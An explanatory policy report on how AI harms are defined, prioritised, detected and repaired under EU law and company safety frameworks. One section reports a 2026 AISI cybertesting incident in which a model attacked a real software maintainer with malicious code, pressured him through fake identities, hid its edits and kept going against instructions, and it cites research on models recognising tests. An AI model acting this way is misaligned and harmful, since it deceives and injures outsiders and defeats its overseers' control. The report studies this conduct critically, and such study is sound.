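Article 3 of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build products on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

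This definition is broader than the one behind the city's form, because it counts harm to society even if nobody can name a victim. But the condition about capabilities narrows it somewhat. Small, old models can discriminate too, so a developer could argue that bias is not specific to advanced ones. That would be harder to argue about help with designing a virus. The Act doesn't settle whether bias counts, but the better answer is that it does, because organisations hand over decisions to a capable model that they would never have trusted to a weak one, so the capability creates the risk.

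The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the definition into a procedure. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts drafted its safety chapter. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

Developers who sign the Code must always assess four specified risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for further risks to health, safety, public security, rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples from the Code's appendix.

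The developer lists these further risks, examines the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises the features that developers should consider under the Code, including whether a risk moves fast, whether its effects compound or cascade, whether those effects are reversible, and whether its impact is asymmetric. The speed criterion makes slow harms, such as declining trust in courts, less likely to be classed as systemic, though some could still qualify because their effects compound.

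Every identified risk, specified or not, then goes through the same steps. The developer writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Under the fourth commitment, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the developer must use the result to decide whether to go ahead with the model. The developer also reports to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

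The two routes differ at the start. A developer must assess the risk that its model could help someone make weapons even if it thinks the model is useless for that, but it can stop once it concludes that bias against second-language writers is not systemic, leaving the fifty cities to deal with the bias themselves. One principle in the Code could help them. Where the evidence is too thin for a full assessment, developers should take account of current rates of adoption and research when they identify risks, so a bias that affects three cities today should count as one that may soon affect fifty.

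In a comment on the Code's first draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that heavy spending on the draft's priority categories would leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, also doubted that anyone could handle those risks by examining a model without its context. The example of the city's caseworkers supports this doubt, since no test of the model would reveal that they have ninety seconds per file. A fixed list still has the advantage that a company cannot quietly leave out the dangers it would find most expensive to control.

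### What can hold up a release

Developers also have their own frameworks, which name capabilities that require certain safeguards before a model with them can be released. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared several of these frameworks with the Code in November 2025. The table shows what three companies' frameworks said at that time. The companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026.

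| Framework | Capabilities that could hold up a release | Persuasion and manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Removed from the framework in this version |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation | Added in this version |
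| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | No threshold |

None of the three had a threshold for discrimination, invasion of privacy or damage to public institutions. Companies deal with these harms mainly through training, testing and usage policies (the rules customers accept when they sign up). A threshold requires someone to show before release that the safeguards are good enough, whereas a company enforces a usage policy after release, by closing a customer's account when it notices a violation.

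OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would rely on its instructions for model behaviour, limits to political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse. To be tracked under the revised framework, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm had to be either sudden or impossible to remedy. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

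Those criteria would exclude most societal harm, even when it is large. If a chatbot shifted votes a little at every election for ten years, the harm would not be sudden, and a company could argue that voters can choose differently next time. The dollar figure wouldn't capture this harm either, because a fair election has no established dollar value.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later and set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Anthropic had considered persuasion not yet well enough understood for such a commitment. The experiments described earlier offer some support for each position, since AI shifted opinions strongly in open debate but hardly at all when it slipped politics into ordinary conversations.

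Another weakness of a usage policy is that it binds only customers, so it offers no protection if the chatbot's owner secretly instructs it to favour a candidate. The Code partly closes this gap, because a company that signs it must assess manipulation even if the company's own framework leaves it out.

### The duty on large platforms

The Digital Services Act covers harms that company frameworks omit. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act sorts the risks into four categories: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on public debate, elections and public security; and effects on public health, children, gender-based violence and people's well-being. It gives none of these categories priority.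 Platforms must reduce the risks they find, pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the results.

The first large batch of reports appeared in November 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group analysed them in 2025 and found that platforms wrote mostly about what users post and much less about how the platforms' own design spreads it. The group also found that platforms gave few figures that would let an outsider judge whether a safeguard worked, and showed little sign of having consulted the people affected. The group campaigns for stricter enforcement, but anyone can check its complaint about missing figures against the reports.

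Audits can only partly make up for this. The Act has no method for assessing effects on rights, so auditors can more easily check that a platform held the meetings and wrote the document than judge whether its conclusions were right. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over misleading verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Those breaches are easier to prove than a poor assessment of effects on an election.

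Grok may provide a better test. In January 2026, after the chatbot had produced huge numbers of sexualised images, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding it to the platform. The Digital Services Act required X to consider such images before the launch. OpenAI's 2025 criteria would not have delayed a release because of them, since they kill nobody directly and harm victims one at a time.

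Societal and catastrophic risks rank equally on paper but do not yet receive equal attention. AI laboratories have spent years building tests for dangerous biological capabilities, while a platform's account of its effect on an election may only list its policies. The difference could arise because one kind of harm is more important or because one is easier to test for.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

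Chin defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's political order. An existential risk is the extreme case, one that would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

People who want to put catastrophic risks first can start from premises that human rights lawyers already accept: severity should count for more than likelihood, and a catastrophe is as bad as possible in scale, scope and reversibility. They can add that the chance of catastrophe is not negligible and that work done now can reduce it, so this work should get money and attention first.

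Much of the argument depends on irreversibility. Societies usually make technology safe by trial and error, but that method fails when the first error is intolerable. The city can learn from 4,000 wrongful suspensions and do better next year. Survivors of a pandemic that someone designed with AI might also learn a great deal, but millions of people would already have died.

The number of people at risk also matters. If the chance that AI will cause 10 million deaths is one in 1,000, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. One objection to simply adding up harms is that enough minor ones, such as headaches, could outweigh a death. That objection doesn't apply here, because each of the 10 million people would lose as much as anyone can.

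This estimate depends on the assumed probability of one in 1,000. If the true chance is one in 100 million, the expected toll falls from 10,000 deaths to a tenth of a death, and an official can't tell from any record of past catastrophes which figure is closer. Chin, who takes these risks seriously, concedes that people mostly describe them in vague terms and rarely explain step by step how they would come about. Because a company can never prove that it has ruled out catastrophe, it could use that uncertainty to postpone work on other harms. This would also be convenient for the company, since people its product has already harmed, unlike hypothetical victims, can ask for compensation.

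Chin traces each risk from hazard to harm. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Breaking a risk up this way lets people disagree about particular steps, such as whether an attacker could get the materials, and shows where a safeguard would help, though it doesn't produce a reliable probability.

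AI companies typically test for only three of Chin's six catastrophic risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control over AI. They usually don't test for the other three, which are gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Someone who puts catastrophe first because of the number of lives at stake has no reason to ignore catastrophes that develop slowly.

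### The case for a narrower "safety"

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk of What?* that AI safety should cover physical and psychological harm but not systemic harm, by which they mean widespread damage to communities, social structures or ecosystems.

Safety engineering developed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where it dealt with deaths, injuries and damaged property, and later with pollution. Fearnley and colleagues think it should now cover psychological harm too. They cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of test prompts. A subtler harm could come from Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians see only the hard ones and may burn out faster. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023,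 which regulates social media, provides a precedent by defining harm as physical or psychological.

The argument against including systemic harm in AI safety has two parts. The first is that to make a system safe, an engineer has to identify a risk, analyse it and judge whether it is acceptable. Damage to democracy develops over years and depends on politics, culture and the economy, so an engineer can't find it by testing a model's answers. The second is that a safety team responsible for every value has no guide to what it should do. Fearnley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that an international declaration in 2023 had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They still consider the excluded harms important, but assign them to "ethical AI", which would cover social, political and economic harm as well as the harms that make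 a system unsafe.

Fearnley and colleagues' proposal would protect the mother in the city's case better than traditional engineering does. They mention systems that falsely accused people of being in debt, and reasonably suppose that those people suffered distress. But the proposal would exclude from safety both the ninefold gap between the minority and everyone else and the practice of suspending people before anyone has checked their files.

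Whether a harm is labelled a safety issue or an ethics issue matters because companies tie their release thresholds to safety. If discrimination is labelled an ethics issue, a company can pass every safety review and release a discriminatory product over the objections of an ethics team that has no power to stop it. Fearnley and colleagues could answer that companies should give the ethics team that power. That would meet the objection, but few companies have an obvious reason to do it unless a law makes them.

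Physical harms are not always easier to measure than societal ones. A sudden loss of control over AI would count as physical harm because it would kill people, but engineers have no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. By contrast, researchers have measured some societal effects, such as how many job applicants are rejected by every employer when all the employers use the same hiring program, and how much a chatbot changes people's opinions.

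Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram, an engineering tool that puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards in between. In their example, a chatbot produces toxic content. Better testing before release makes this less likely, and limits on use reduce the damage.

The same diagram can describe a chatbot that secretly favours a candidate. The cause is a hidden instruction, which an outside inspection of the chatbot's instructions might catch. The consequence is a distorted election, and the right-hand side of the diagram has few entries because hardly anything repairs an election afterwards. An engineer can learn this without estimating a probability. "Declining trust in democracy" does not fit the diagram because it has no single event to put in the middle. Safety teams could reasonably take on societal harms that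 start from an identifiable failure, and leave diffuse trends to researchers and legislators.

### The case that slow harms deserve equal rank

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as an AI system seizing power. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

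*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. On this account, institutions have less reason to keep people content as AI takes over these roles, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. The effects reinforce each other. A company that no longer employs many people can spend its profits on lobbying, and a state that lives on taxes from such companies has less to fear from voters.

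The city, for example, currently needs its residents' taxes and its caseworkers' labour. If most of its revenue came from a few data centres and software did the casework, wrongly suspended claimants could not withhold anything the city needed, and they could not count on a sympathetic official to notice them.

The argument for ranking slow harms equally with sudden ones is that they are already happening, that they weaken the courts, newspapers and elections a society uses to correct its mistakes, and that past some point people may be unable to recover what they have lost. If so, slow harms can be just as severe as sudden ones by the usual tests of scale, scope and reversibility.

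The weakest step in the argument is from harms that are happening now to harms that accumulate. Governments already cause harm on the scale of thousands of wrongful suspensions, and a court can stop it, as in the Dutch SyRI case. Such suspensions may be unrelated to the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Many past changes alarmed people but didn't build up to a disaster, because societies adapted. Almost any harm "may accumulate", and a framework that ranks all harms equally doesn't help anyone decide which to address first.

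This objection shows that the category as a whole should not rank equally, but particular harms within it still might. An assessor can look for signs that a harm compounds, such as a loss of the skills or institutions needed to reverse it. When the city's caseworkers stop applying the law themselves, the council loses the people who could take over if it switched off the score, whereas a late payment causes no such loss. Chin also points out that second-order effects, such as political instability after mass unemployment, get too little attention.

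The suspensions deserve action whether or not they are linked to catastrophe, because the city wronged its claimants and so owes them their money. Making their claim depend on a forecast about civilisation would weaken it, since the forecast might be wrong.

Catastrophic risks and slow harms call for different measures. A risk of mass death is a good reason for a threshold that can stop a release, because the harm cannot be repaired afterwards. When harm is already happening, there is good reason to set a deadline for repairing it and a budget that the company cannot spend on something else whenever a new danger appears. If both need the same engineers, the more severe harm should usually come first, provided somebody can explain how it would happen. Slow harms that destroy the means of correcting them should be treated as catastrophes.

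### A software maintainer as a test case

An incident in July 2026 raised concerns for all these camps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

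In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer had no part in the test. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

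During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue. A simulator answered its commands so that nobody could be harmed.

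After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack was out of scope and would hurt a real person. Yet it continued the attack or prepared to in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. Its reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. When asked directly about this, it cited a file in the project in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such a file for their AI coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks encourages it, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

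They also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in between 0% and 8%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The low figures for Anthropic's newer models don't clearly show improvement either, because those models more often recognised that they were being tested.

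People who prioritise catastrophic risks would consider this incident a near miss. It did little damage, but it showed a capable system pursuing a goal by deception and persisting despite the evidence, and a stronger system might succeed. Scoring severity only by outcome would rank the incident near the bottom, which is a good reason not to score near misses that way.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which is accurate if harm means damage. But an AI system run by a public body deceived the maintainer, a private person, and tried to use them to spread malicious code. Under the definition that also covers secret profiling, that can be a wrong even though the plan failed. Fearnley and colleagues would count any distress the maintainer suffered, and the damage to users' computers if the code had gone through. They would leave out the effect on open-source software, which depends on maintainers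 accepting help from strangers. If fake contributors become common, maintainers may stop accepting that help, which is the kind of slow loss that concerns Kasirzadeh.

Information would be lost if AISI had to log the incident under only one of these headings. If it were logged only as loss of control, the response would include research on the model but perhaps no message to the maintainer. An entry that described only an attack on one person might lead to an apology but no investigation of why the model did it. AISI did both kinds of work. It had GitHub, which hosts the project, notify the users the model had contacted, and it removed what the agents had left behind.

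The question of priority mattered most before the test began, when AISI decided to allow internet access. AISI wanted to know what these models could do in the hands of a capable attacker, because that information helps to prevent catastrophes. The decision put strangers at risk without their knowledge or consent. AISI writes that it had judged this acceptable for earlier models and failed to reconsider soon enough as models improved.

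The test could have served the same purpose at less risk to outsiders, because AISI already used finer controls on network access in all its other evaluations. The importance of preventing catastrophe did not excuse omitting them. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it is acting.

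## How harms are found before and after deployment

An organisation can only score, weigh or repair a harm that somebody has noticed. The best evidence on how organisations look for harm to people's rights is *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers held 38 interviews about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They interviewed 11 providers, 10 deployers, five organisations that were both, and 12 experts, and concentrated on systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Another 18 members of the public, whom FRA calls rights holders, took part in interviews or focus groups, six each on education, employment and law enforcement.

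None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also looked for bias, but without a regular procedure. One deployer in the employment sector measured bias by age and gender, which raised awareness in the organisation but led to no new measures or policies.

Interviewees also tended to overlook the right closest to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits the right to social security. The city could make the same mistake with its fraud score. Officials who think only about data protection may store claimants' files securely but never ask how many people are losing money they are entitled to.

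The finding about education comes from only five interviews with providers and deployers, and the one about law enforcement from only three. FRA describes the results as a partial picture, and outsiders cannot check the answers because it promised anonymity. The study also documents what some organisations did before the AI Act's duties to assess rights applied, when many interviewees were waiting for guidance.

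### Questionnaires and checklists

A checklist can remind assessors of rights they had not considered, and several interviewees asked for one. FRA outlines a four-step assessment. The assessor describes the system, identifies the people it may affect, examines their rights, and judges whether any interference is necessary and proportionate. The third step always covers privacy and data protection, equality, and the right to an effective remedy, and the assessor then adds rights specific to the field, such as social security in the city's case.

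The interviews suggest that prompts, such as the questions in a checklist, help people identify risks, but not always enough, because the person answering may not know enough about the subject. A deployer in education recognised that children's rights were relevant once the interviewer raised them. A provider of software that identifies asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum even when prompted, though it later said that the software's evidence might influence the asylum decision. An expert explained that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

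*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a fuller method in five phases, mainly for public authorities. In the first phase, the city would decide who carries out the assessment, whom to consult and what resources they need. In the second, it would write scenarios, such as a claimant losing her home while she waits for an appeal, rate their severity and likelihood, and choose safeguards. In the third, it would decide whether to use the score at all, then publish a summary. The fourth phase is monitoring, and the fifth is consultation, which runs through all the others.

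ECNL warns against treating the assessment as a form to fill in after the decision. Its online course for campaign groups, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, lists signs of a weak assessment, including a verdict of "minimal risk" without evidence, a discussion only of privacy, and no mention of alternatives to AI. These signs help expose careless work, but even a careful assessor can't learn from a questionnaire how many people the city will wrongly suspend.

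### Consulting the people affected

People who will be affected by a system often know things its designers don't. ECNL gives the example of migrant organisations, which can tell a welfare office that some claimants live in informal housing or have documents that don't match. A fraud model may treat either as suspicious, and its developers couldn't learn from the data that there is an innocent explanation.

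FRA's conversations with six parents show that people can find such problems with little prior knowledge of the technology. Only one parent had heard of software that assesses children's reading, yet some pointed out that it might misjudge a child who stutters or speaks a dialect.

HUDERIA describes consultation in five steps:

1. **Stakeholder analysis.** The team identifies who may be affected, who is most at risk and who has the least influence over the system. In the city, these would include minority claimants and people without savings.
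2. **Positionality reflection.** Team members consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. Officials who have never missed a rent payment may underestimate the effect of a week's delay.
3. **Objectives.** The team decides what it wants to learn and what the consultation can influence.
4. **Method.** It chooses interviews, workshops or other formats that suit the people concerned. An online survey would miss claimants without internet access.
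5. **Implementation.** The team carries out the consultation and documents it.

The Council of Europe describes these steps as illustrative, and a team may skip consultation. The April 2026 edition refers readers to guidance with detailed questions and examples of consultation methods, but that guidance did not yet exist. The Council of Europe has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for it.

*Proposing PaFRIA* presents a method specifically for the AI Act's FRIAs. The method's designers revised it repeatedly with deployers, affected users and experts, and found six clusters of tensions, which they turned into design principles. If affected people help design the assessment as well as answer its questions, they can object when the form leaves out what worries them most.

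Consultation also misses some harms. The city can invite a minority association to a meeting, but not the night-time applicants, who don't know that they form a group. Many people don't know that a system exists. Two deployers told FRA that asylum applicants are not informed when officials use AI to search for information about their home countries. A meeting also includes too few people to establish how common a problem is.

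### Whether consultation changes decisions

Critics object that consultation is often token. An organisation can invite people after it has signed the contract, go ahead without changing its plans, and then cite the meeting as evidence that the community was involved. This may leave claimants worse off than if nobody had asked them. The AI Act gives them little protection, because it encourages consultation in its preamble but does not require it.

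The consumer federation CECU argues that participation is meaningful only if the organisation addresses people's concerns, explains its decisions and remains able to halt the project. CECU also wants participation to be funded. Without funding, a claimant who takes a day off work to attend a workshop loses a day's pay. Because nobody elected the people at the workshop, an official could fairly object to giving them a veto, but not to explaining in writing why the city rejected their advice.

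There is little evidence that consultation has changed a decision to use AI. *Proposing PaFRIA* summarises results about the design of the method, not about any organisation's choice to drop or alter a system. The section of ECNL's course on how FRIAs work in real life offers an expert's advice on what to look for, but no case in which a deployer changed its plans. The duty to carry out FRIAs does not yet apply, so the shortage of cases does not prove that they will fail.

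The closest example in FRA's study is a deployer that realised its reading software might underrate children who speak another language at home. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and add a way to register these pupils. FRA does not attribute this change to consultation with parents or pupils.

FRA's *Better legislation* (2025) found that human rights assessments of proposed laws were often superficial, with too little outside consultation and too little evaluation once the laws were in force. The city could show whether its own consultation had an effect by publishing its plan beforehand, listing the objections it received and marking what it changed.

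### Tests with results split by group

Testing can measure errors that a consultation only reveals. The city could run the score on a random sample of old cases, have caseworkers investigate each one thoroughly, and compare the error rates for different groups. In a sample of 500 claimants, about 50 would belong to the minority. At current error rates, the city would wrongly suspend roughly ten of them and ten of the other 450, so the disparity would be obvious.

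Detecting smaller gaps requires much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 2% at the usual significance threshold, the city would need about 1,100 people from each group. Checking older minority women separately would require still more files. A report of "no significant difference" may therefore mean only that the sample was too small.

Missing data can distort the comparison. A recruitment company told FRA that it used nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity because CVs often leave ethnicity out. If most of the city's minority residents are citizens, this method would count them in the majority and hide much of the disparity. The result also depends on the measure used. One organisation using AI in employment said that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". The city should therefore choose its measure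 before it sees the results.

An audit can also miss discrimination by checking the wrong characteristics. A deployer told FRA that two audits of a system for assessing prisoners had found no bias related to the variables the system used, but an expert said it appeared to assign systematically higher risk levels to Roma prisoners. Both accounts could be true if ethnicity was not one of those variables, because other facts about a prisoner's life can act as proxies for ethnicity.

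Outside auditors can find problems even when officials are secretive. Catalonia's prison system has used an algorithm called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions such as parole. According to CECU, prisoners were not told how it assessed them, and journalists uncovered much of what the public knows about it. Outside audits found that its risk levels did not reliably match how often prisoners reoffended, and that it treated prisoners with addiction or mental health problems more harshly. The auditors had only limited samples, so their results are less certain than results from the full records would be. Officials could resolve this uncertainty by giving independent researchers access to those records.

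### Field trials

A field trial can show how caseworkers will use the score, which a test on old files can't. The city might first run the model for several months without letting it affect payments. It could then show the scores to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and have a second official check every file before a payment stopped. If the caseworkers who saw scores approved more wrongful suspensions than the others, the city would have good evidence that the scores were misleading them.

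Trials are difficult to run well because they have to last long enough for habits to form, and participants usually know they are being watched. Interviewees who work on public benefits mentioned both problems to FRA. A caseworker who knows about the trial may spend ten minutes on a file that would normally get ninety seconds, which would make the results look too good.

Rare harms are also easy to miss. If the score would lead to 30 evictions among 100,000 claimants, there would be about a 74% chance of no evictions in a trial with 1,000 people, even if the trial let payments stop. The Council of Europe recommends gradual introduction partly because it lets an organisation find problems while few people are exposed. The second official's check matters because those few people still need protection. A trial can also lead an organisation to end a project, as happened with a welfare-fraud model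 in Amsterdam.

### Two ways to classify an incident

After deployment, journalists, courts and researchers discover harms that the organisation missed or kept quiet. Incident databases collect their reports. One of these databases, AIAAIC, had recorded more than 1,500 incidents and issues when its volunteers published *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* in 2024. The taxonomy has nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. It divides these into 69 specific harms, and one incident can involve several.

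The research centre CSET takes a more general approach. Its *Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm* divides harm into tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which they can't observe directly or which has no material or physical effect. Users can add their own categories. Both schemes separate harm that has happened from harm that might happen.

Suppose a newspaper exposes the city's wrongful suspensions, reports one eviction and warns that more are likely. The schemes would classify these harms roughly as follows.

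| Harm in the city | AIAAIC | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Lost payments | Financial loss; loss of benefits | Tangible, occurred |
| The reported eviction | Loss of livelihood | Tangible, occurred |
| Further evictions | Loss of livelihood, marked "potential" | Tangible, possible |
| Higher error rate for the minority | Discrimination | Probably intangible, occurred |
| Claimants' humiliation | Loss of dignity | Intangible, occurred |
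| Caseworkers no longer applying the law themselves | Over-reliance; loss of due process | Intangible, if it counts as AI harm |

AIAAIC's scheme shows that a lost payment is both a financial loss and a denial of something the claimant is entitled to, but an analyst who added up the entries would count the payment twice. CSET's division avoids this double counting but is less informative, and the word "intangible" may make discrimination sound less real than a bank charge. The distinction is also hard to apply here, because anyone with the city's figures can verify the disparity.

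The definitions also differ on the last row. CSET requires a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system. The caseworkers' haste comes partly from the city's savings target, so an analyst using CSET's definition might exclude it. AIAAIC includes damage that results from the *use* of a system, which covers what managers do with it. This wider definition is better for finding harm to people, though it makes the cause harder to establish.

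Even with clear definitions, people classify incidents differently. AIAAIC's volunteers produced more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents to find out where they disagreed, and revised the definitions accordingly. The working group published the taxonomy before anyone outside the group had tested it. The group also warns that AIAAIC and the separate AI Incident Database produce inconsistent outputs because they define harms differently, so researchers can't simply combine their totals.

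### Why incident counts are not harm rates

The number of reports about a system depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

The number of harms reported to a database depends on how dangerous a system is, how often people use it and what share of its harms get reported. Suppose people use one system a million times, and it harms someone in one of every 1,000 uses. If 1% of those 1,000 harms are reported, the database receives ten reports. Suppose people use a second system only 10,000 times, but it harms someone in one of every 100 uses. If 10% of those 100 harms are reported, the database also receives ten reports, although the second system is ten times as dangerous per use. A rise in reports may therefore mean that AI has become more harmful, that more people use it or that more journalists are investigating it.

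What counts as one incident varies. A database could record the city's 4,000 wrongful suspensions as a single incident because one newspaper investigation revealed them all, while a chatbot's insult to one customer would also count as one.

The share of harms that gets reported is usually unknown and probably very uneven. AIAAIC's volunteers point out that companies and public bodies have little incentive to disclose incidents that could damage their reputation or lead to a lawsuit. Complaint systems are often hard to find and slow to respond. Reporting also affects how harms are labelled. AIAAIC labels a harm "actual" only if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, so an unreported eviction might be labelled "potential" or not appear at all.

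Slow and diffuse harms are especially likely to be missing from incident databases. For example, hundreds of residents might stop claiming benefits because they fear being accused of fraud. This would have no specific date, the city would never have suspended their benefits, and few would tell a reporter that they had given up money they needed. AIAAIC has categories for growing inequality and declining trust in institutions, but these stay empty if no one writes about particular cases.

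### Public registers

A public register lists AI systems whether or not they have caused an incident. A claimants' group could learn from it that the city uses a fraud score, who supplied it and which other cities bought it. If several cities using the same model later received similar complaints, the group would have reason to suspect a shared fault.

The EU database will partly serve this purpose for high-risk systems, and will include summaries of public bodies' fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). However, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that only the European Commission and the responsible authorities can see. Outside scrutiny would be particularly useful in these areas, because a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or send them back to danger.

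The Dutch government's algorithm register covers a wider range of systems, including simpler and lower-risk tools. Registration is currently voluntary, but ECNL reports that the government intends to make it mandatory for algorithms with a significant impact. While it is voluntary, an office that wants to avoid questions can leave its system out, so readers can't easily tell what is missing.

When the summary of an assessment is too vague, ECNL advises campaigners to request the full assessment under freedom of information law, along with minutes and purchasing documents. It suggests approaching the deployer first, because supervisory authorities have confidentiality duties under the AI Act. The documents may show that the deployer knew about a risk and did nothing, but they won't reveal a harm it never looked for.

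### Monitoring over years

To find harms that build up slowly, someone has to keep measuring what happens to people. HUDERIA calls for reviews throughout a system's life, since the law, the population and people's behaviour can change after the first assessment. The city could track appeals, evictions and the share of eligible residents who claim benefits, with separate figures for each group. It could also test each year whether caseworkers can still decide cases correctly without the score.

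This requires information from outside the office that runs the system. A deployer of asylum software told FRA that it sends reports to the security authorities but never hears what the authorities do with them. The benefits office would have a similar problem if it recorded whose benefits it suspended but never learned from the housing office which of those people had lost their homes.

Suppose 12,500 minority residents are eligible for benefits and 80% of them claim before the city introduces its score. Three years later, only 70% do. In a similar city without a score, the share falls from 80% to 77% over the same period. The decline is seven percentage points larger in the first city, so the score may have frightened 875 eligible people out of claiming.

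The comparison doesn't prove that the score caused the decline, because a local newspaper campaign against benefit fraud could have had the same effect. Researchers could interview people who stopped claiming and check whether the decline was steepest in neighbourhoods with the most wrongful suspensions. But they can't do any of this well unless the city has recorded how many eligible people were claiming before it switched the score on.

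## How harms are prevented, reduced and repaired

The Council of Europe's HUDERIA ends with a mitigation plan that ranks four responses to harm from most to least preferred. An organisation should first try to avoid the harm by changing the system or its use at the outset. If that isn't possible, it should mitigate the harm by making it smaller or less likely. Once people have suffered harm, the organisation should restore them to their earlier position or an equivalent one. Compensation comes last, for cases where the other responses are neither possible nor effective.

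This order makes sense for the city because checking files before stopping any payment would cost far less than compensating people afterwards. Compensation would also come too late for a family that had lost its home.

An organisation may need several responses at once. The city, for example, should repay the mother and stop suspending other people in the same way. The Council of Europe wants the plan to state who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, for affected people to be told in accessible terms what remedies they have. The table applies the four responses to each level of harm in the city.

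| Response | Person | Group | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Keep paying until a caseworker has checked the file | Do not train the model on records of biased investigations | Do not automate judgements that the law leaves to officials |
| Mitigate | Offer emergency payments during an appeal | Compare error rates and correct the model | Have caseworkers regularly decide cases without the score |
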